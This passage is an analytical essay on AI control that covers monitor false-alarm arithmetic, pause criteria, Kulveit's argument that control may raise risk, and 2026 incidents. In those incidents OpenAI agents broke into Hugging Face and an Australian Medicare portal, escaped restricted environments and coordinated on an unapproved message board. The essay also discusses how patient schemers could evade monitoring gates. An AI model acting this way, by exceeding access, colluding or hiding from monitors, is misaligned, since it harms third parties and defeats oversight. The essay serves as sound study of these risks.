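Suppose the company extends its gate to everything the agent does, and one action in a million is hostile. The gate flags 90 per cent of hostile actions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will on average flag 0.9 hostile ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 will mark a hostile action, even though the gate catches most hostile actions.

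The gate is 900 times as likely to flag a hostile action as a harmless one (0.9/0.001), so a flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 900. But those odds started at about one to a million, so a flag raises them to only about one to 1,100.

A second check on the flagged actions would help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds that an action is hostile by another 900, and about 45 per cent of the actions that fail both checks are hostile. But the share of hostile actions caught falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two AI monitors with similar training may flag the same unusual but harmless order.

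The company could also check fewer actions. If it uses the same gate only on DNA orders, and one order in 1,000 is hostile, about 47 per cent of flags are real. Flags from a gate on a few dangerous actions are therefore much more likely to be real than flags from one that covers everything, provided that hostile actions are more common among the ones it covers.

At the largest AI companies, the number of false alarms is also a problem, because even a low error rate produces many of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, each billion runs would produce a million false alarms. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, with AI models doing part of the work,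 according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What would justify a pause

Pausing is worthwhile if pL > c, where p is the probability that a flag is real, L is the loss that a pause would prevent if the flag is real, and c is the cost of the pause. The loss has to be more than 1,100 times the cost when p is one in 1,100, but only a little over twice the cost when p is 45 per cent.

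A catastrophe could easily be 1,100 times as bad as a week without the agent. If so, by this rule the company should pause after every flag, but with about 1,000 false flags in every million actions, it would hardly get any work done. It needs a less disruptive investigation before each pause to remove most of the false alarms.

To persuade executives or a government, investigators would have to rule out innocent explanations. They could recreate the situation and check whether the agent repeats the action, particularly when no assigned task would explain it. The agent's written reasoning would also help, if it accurately reflects what the agent was trying to do. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report on the July break-in for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, and noted that METR's report did quote it.

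An outside investigator with access to the original records is more convincing than the developer, which has commercial reasons to play down a flag, or a rival or campaigner, who may have reasons to exaggerate it. The developer could also decide in advance which findings would trigger a pause. Otherwise, its managers will have to argue about what the evidence means just when a pause would be most expensive.

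### What a clean record is worth

A year without a confirmed bypass attempt should reassure a company about an agent only to the extent that a scheming agent would probably have made an attempt and the gate would probably have recorded it. If the company doesn't consider both, it may conclude too readily that the agent is safe.

Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent is scheming, and it investigates every flag well enough to dismiss the false ones. The table shows the chance that remains after a year with no confirmed attempt. All the inputs are invented.

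| Chance that a scheming agent tries during the year | Chance that the gate reveals an attempt | Chance of scheming after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 10% | Just under 10% |

A year with no recorded bypass attempts is strong evidence of safety only in the top row. An agent that knows about the gate and expects to fail may wait for a better opportunity, and one that is skilled enough may act without leaving a record. In both cases the log looks exactly like a safe agent's, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

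Bypass attempts therefore also stop providing warnings above some level of capability, which may differ from the upper edge of the capability window. An agent that doesn't try to hide may get past the gate but leave plenty of evidence, so the company would still be warned after the gate had failed. A patient schemer could stop producing warnings while the gate is still strong enough to stop it. The gate would still be preventing harm, but the company could not tell whether the agent was harmless or patient.

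### Kulveit's argument that control can raise the risk

In March 2025 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that AI control might increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. He expects AI incidents to range fairly smoothly from trivial to catastrophic. In his view, control would mostly prevent the small and medium incidents that would otherwise have alarmed society while it could still respond. The remaining incidents would involve cleverer and stealthier systems. A record of successful prevention could also give people false confidence.

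Kulveit thinks it matters a lot who gets the evidence. If a company's safety team catches a model trying to escape, he doesn't expect the company to shut down. He compares this with aviation, where people in the field often already knew about a problem but governments acted only after fatal accidents. He also mentions Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot whose strange behaviour unsettled people outside the AI companies in 2023, and guesses that good control measures would have prevented the episode.

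A defender of control replied in the comments that it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it. The defender asked Kulveit to name events that control would prevent, that would lead society to act against misalignment, and that would carry little enough existential risk to be worth having.

The defender's best example of an escape that would alarm people more than a failed attempt was a fairly weak AI that gets out and does a lot of obvious damage while having less than a 1 per cent chance of taking power. The defender thought this unlikely, because an AI with a good strategy for gaining power would do better to sabotage research quietly, or to escape and wait, and the public might never see either. In most such cases, either the company would catch the AI or nobody would.

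Kulveit was unpersuaded. He distrusts arguments that go through a list of possible failures, and he thinks even quite capable AI may be bad at seeking power without being noticed. He also suspects that AI systems will gain a lot of influence over the company staff who work with them, for example through long conversations about alignment. If so, the people who interpret a warning might be less independent than they seem. The defender thought control research could address this too.

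The two also disagreed about how society would respond. The defender did not expect accidents that the public would notice, especially fatal ones, until it was too late. Another commenter expected society to take little notice of strange AI behaviour until large numbers of people lost their jobs, and then to respond suddenly.

Kulveit's case depends on how much more an incident would reduce later risk than a blocked attempt would, which the exchange leaves open. If an incident carries a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, letting it happen makes sense only if the public alarm lowers later risk by over 1 percentage point more than blocking the attempt would. That is quite possible if companies keep blocked attempts secret, but there is much less to gain from letting an attempt succeed if they publish convincing evidence of the ones they block.

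### Three incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test answers from its production database. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that models had reached the internet by 26 May and that a team at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in itself. On 21 July, eight weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

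OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also began rewriting its main safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some government leaders renewed calls for curbs on AI.

The second incident became public later, although it happened first. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the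 agency that runs the portal, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

On 10 November, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promised a new regulator that could impose large fines. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue.

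The recommendations are more tentative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the reviewers advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, and the government has not published their findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. As of early December, the government had promised a reporting duty but not enacted one, and it planned to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

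The third incident was on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, so OpenAI made repairs and tightened limits on internet access.

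OpenAI also reported that these tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is only modest reassurance, because a very capable agent may not need a trivial route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A clean monitoring record is weak evidence of safety while such a flaw exists. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

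### How the incidents bear on Kulveit's argument

The Hugging Face break-in comes close to meeting all three of the defender's conditions. In its August report, quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, OpenAI claimed that monitoring it introduced after the break-in would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but if it is right, better control would probably have prevented the incident. The break-in also moved people to act, and the agents, which were looking for test answers, seem to have posed little existential risk.

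Events in the weeks before the incident also support Kulveit's argument. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes how the agents' heavy use of one internal service caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI locked the service down before it understood the scale of what the agents were doing. It had records and people looking at them, so the failure was in interpreting the warning and responding to it. OpenAI called the events a "warning shot for us and the world" only after another company had suffered a break-in.

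Specialists had less reason to be surprised. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested frontier models could carry out such an attack. If that evidence existed and the big changes came only after a real break-in, then a visible failure can apparently prompt people to act when test results do not.

There is also some evidence of false confidence. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability and expected the test environment to contain the models. Relying on that one barrier made its failure more serious. But control researchers usually recommend several layers, so this is a better argument against relying on a single safeguard than against control.

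In the Medicare breach, control produced the kind of public warning that Kulveit feared it would remove. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records after the July break-in, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not told the Australian government. Without that search, the breach might not have alarmed anyone. As the defender had pointed out, control includes this kind of detection after the fact.

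The September incident also suggests that a contained failure can be enough to stop training. However, OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny because of what happened in July, so it may have reacted more strongly than it would have a year earlier. It also resumed training its most capable models within two weeks, although it says its stricter security has caused great cost and delay to frontier research.

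The incidents support Kulveit's claim that warnings inside a company are easy to ignore, but they do not show that weaker gates would be safer. A company can block an attempt and still publish the evidence. The Australian reviewers suggested legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, which might make such disclosure more common. We don't yet know whether the public would react as strongly to a near miss as to a break-in.

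### What the incidents reveal about scheming

In all three incidents, agents did things their developer had not authorised, but scheming also requires a hidden aim. OpenAI attributes the July break-in to the models' fixation on "a rather narrow testing goal". The Medicare agent was looking for figures that somebody had asked it to find. In both cases the company had set the task, though it would have rejected the methods.

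Persistence may explain much of this behaviour. OpenAI describes a model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its test environment, including by looking for ways around them, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. Such an agent can be dangerous without planning to deceive its developer, and a gate would be useful against it for the same reasons.

The Hugging Face case is harder to dismiss because the agents coordinated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents organising a break-in over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. The messages show that agents can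 cooperate against a safeguard without anyone asking them to, which gives less reason to hope that separate AI systems would not collude. They do not establish that the agents had a lasting aim of their own beyond the test.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often AI systems scheme, because they include only the cases that somebody found, and the agents involved left extensive records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that number depends on how hard the company looked as well as on how its agents behaved. An agent that schemed in 2026 and hid it successfully would not appear in these reports.
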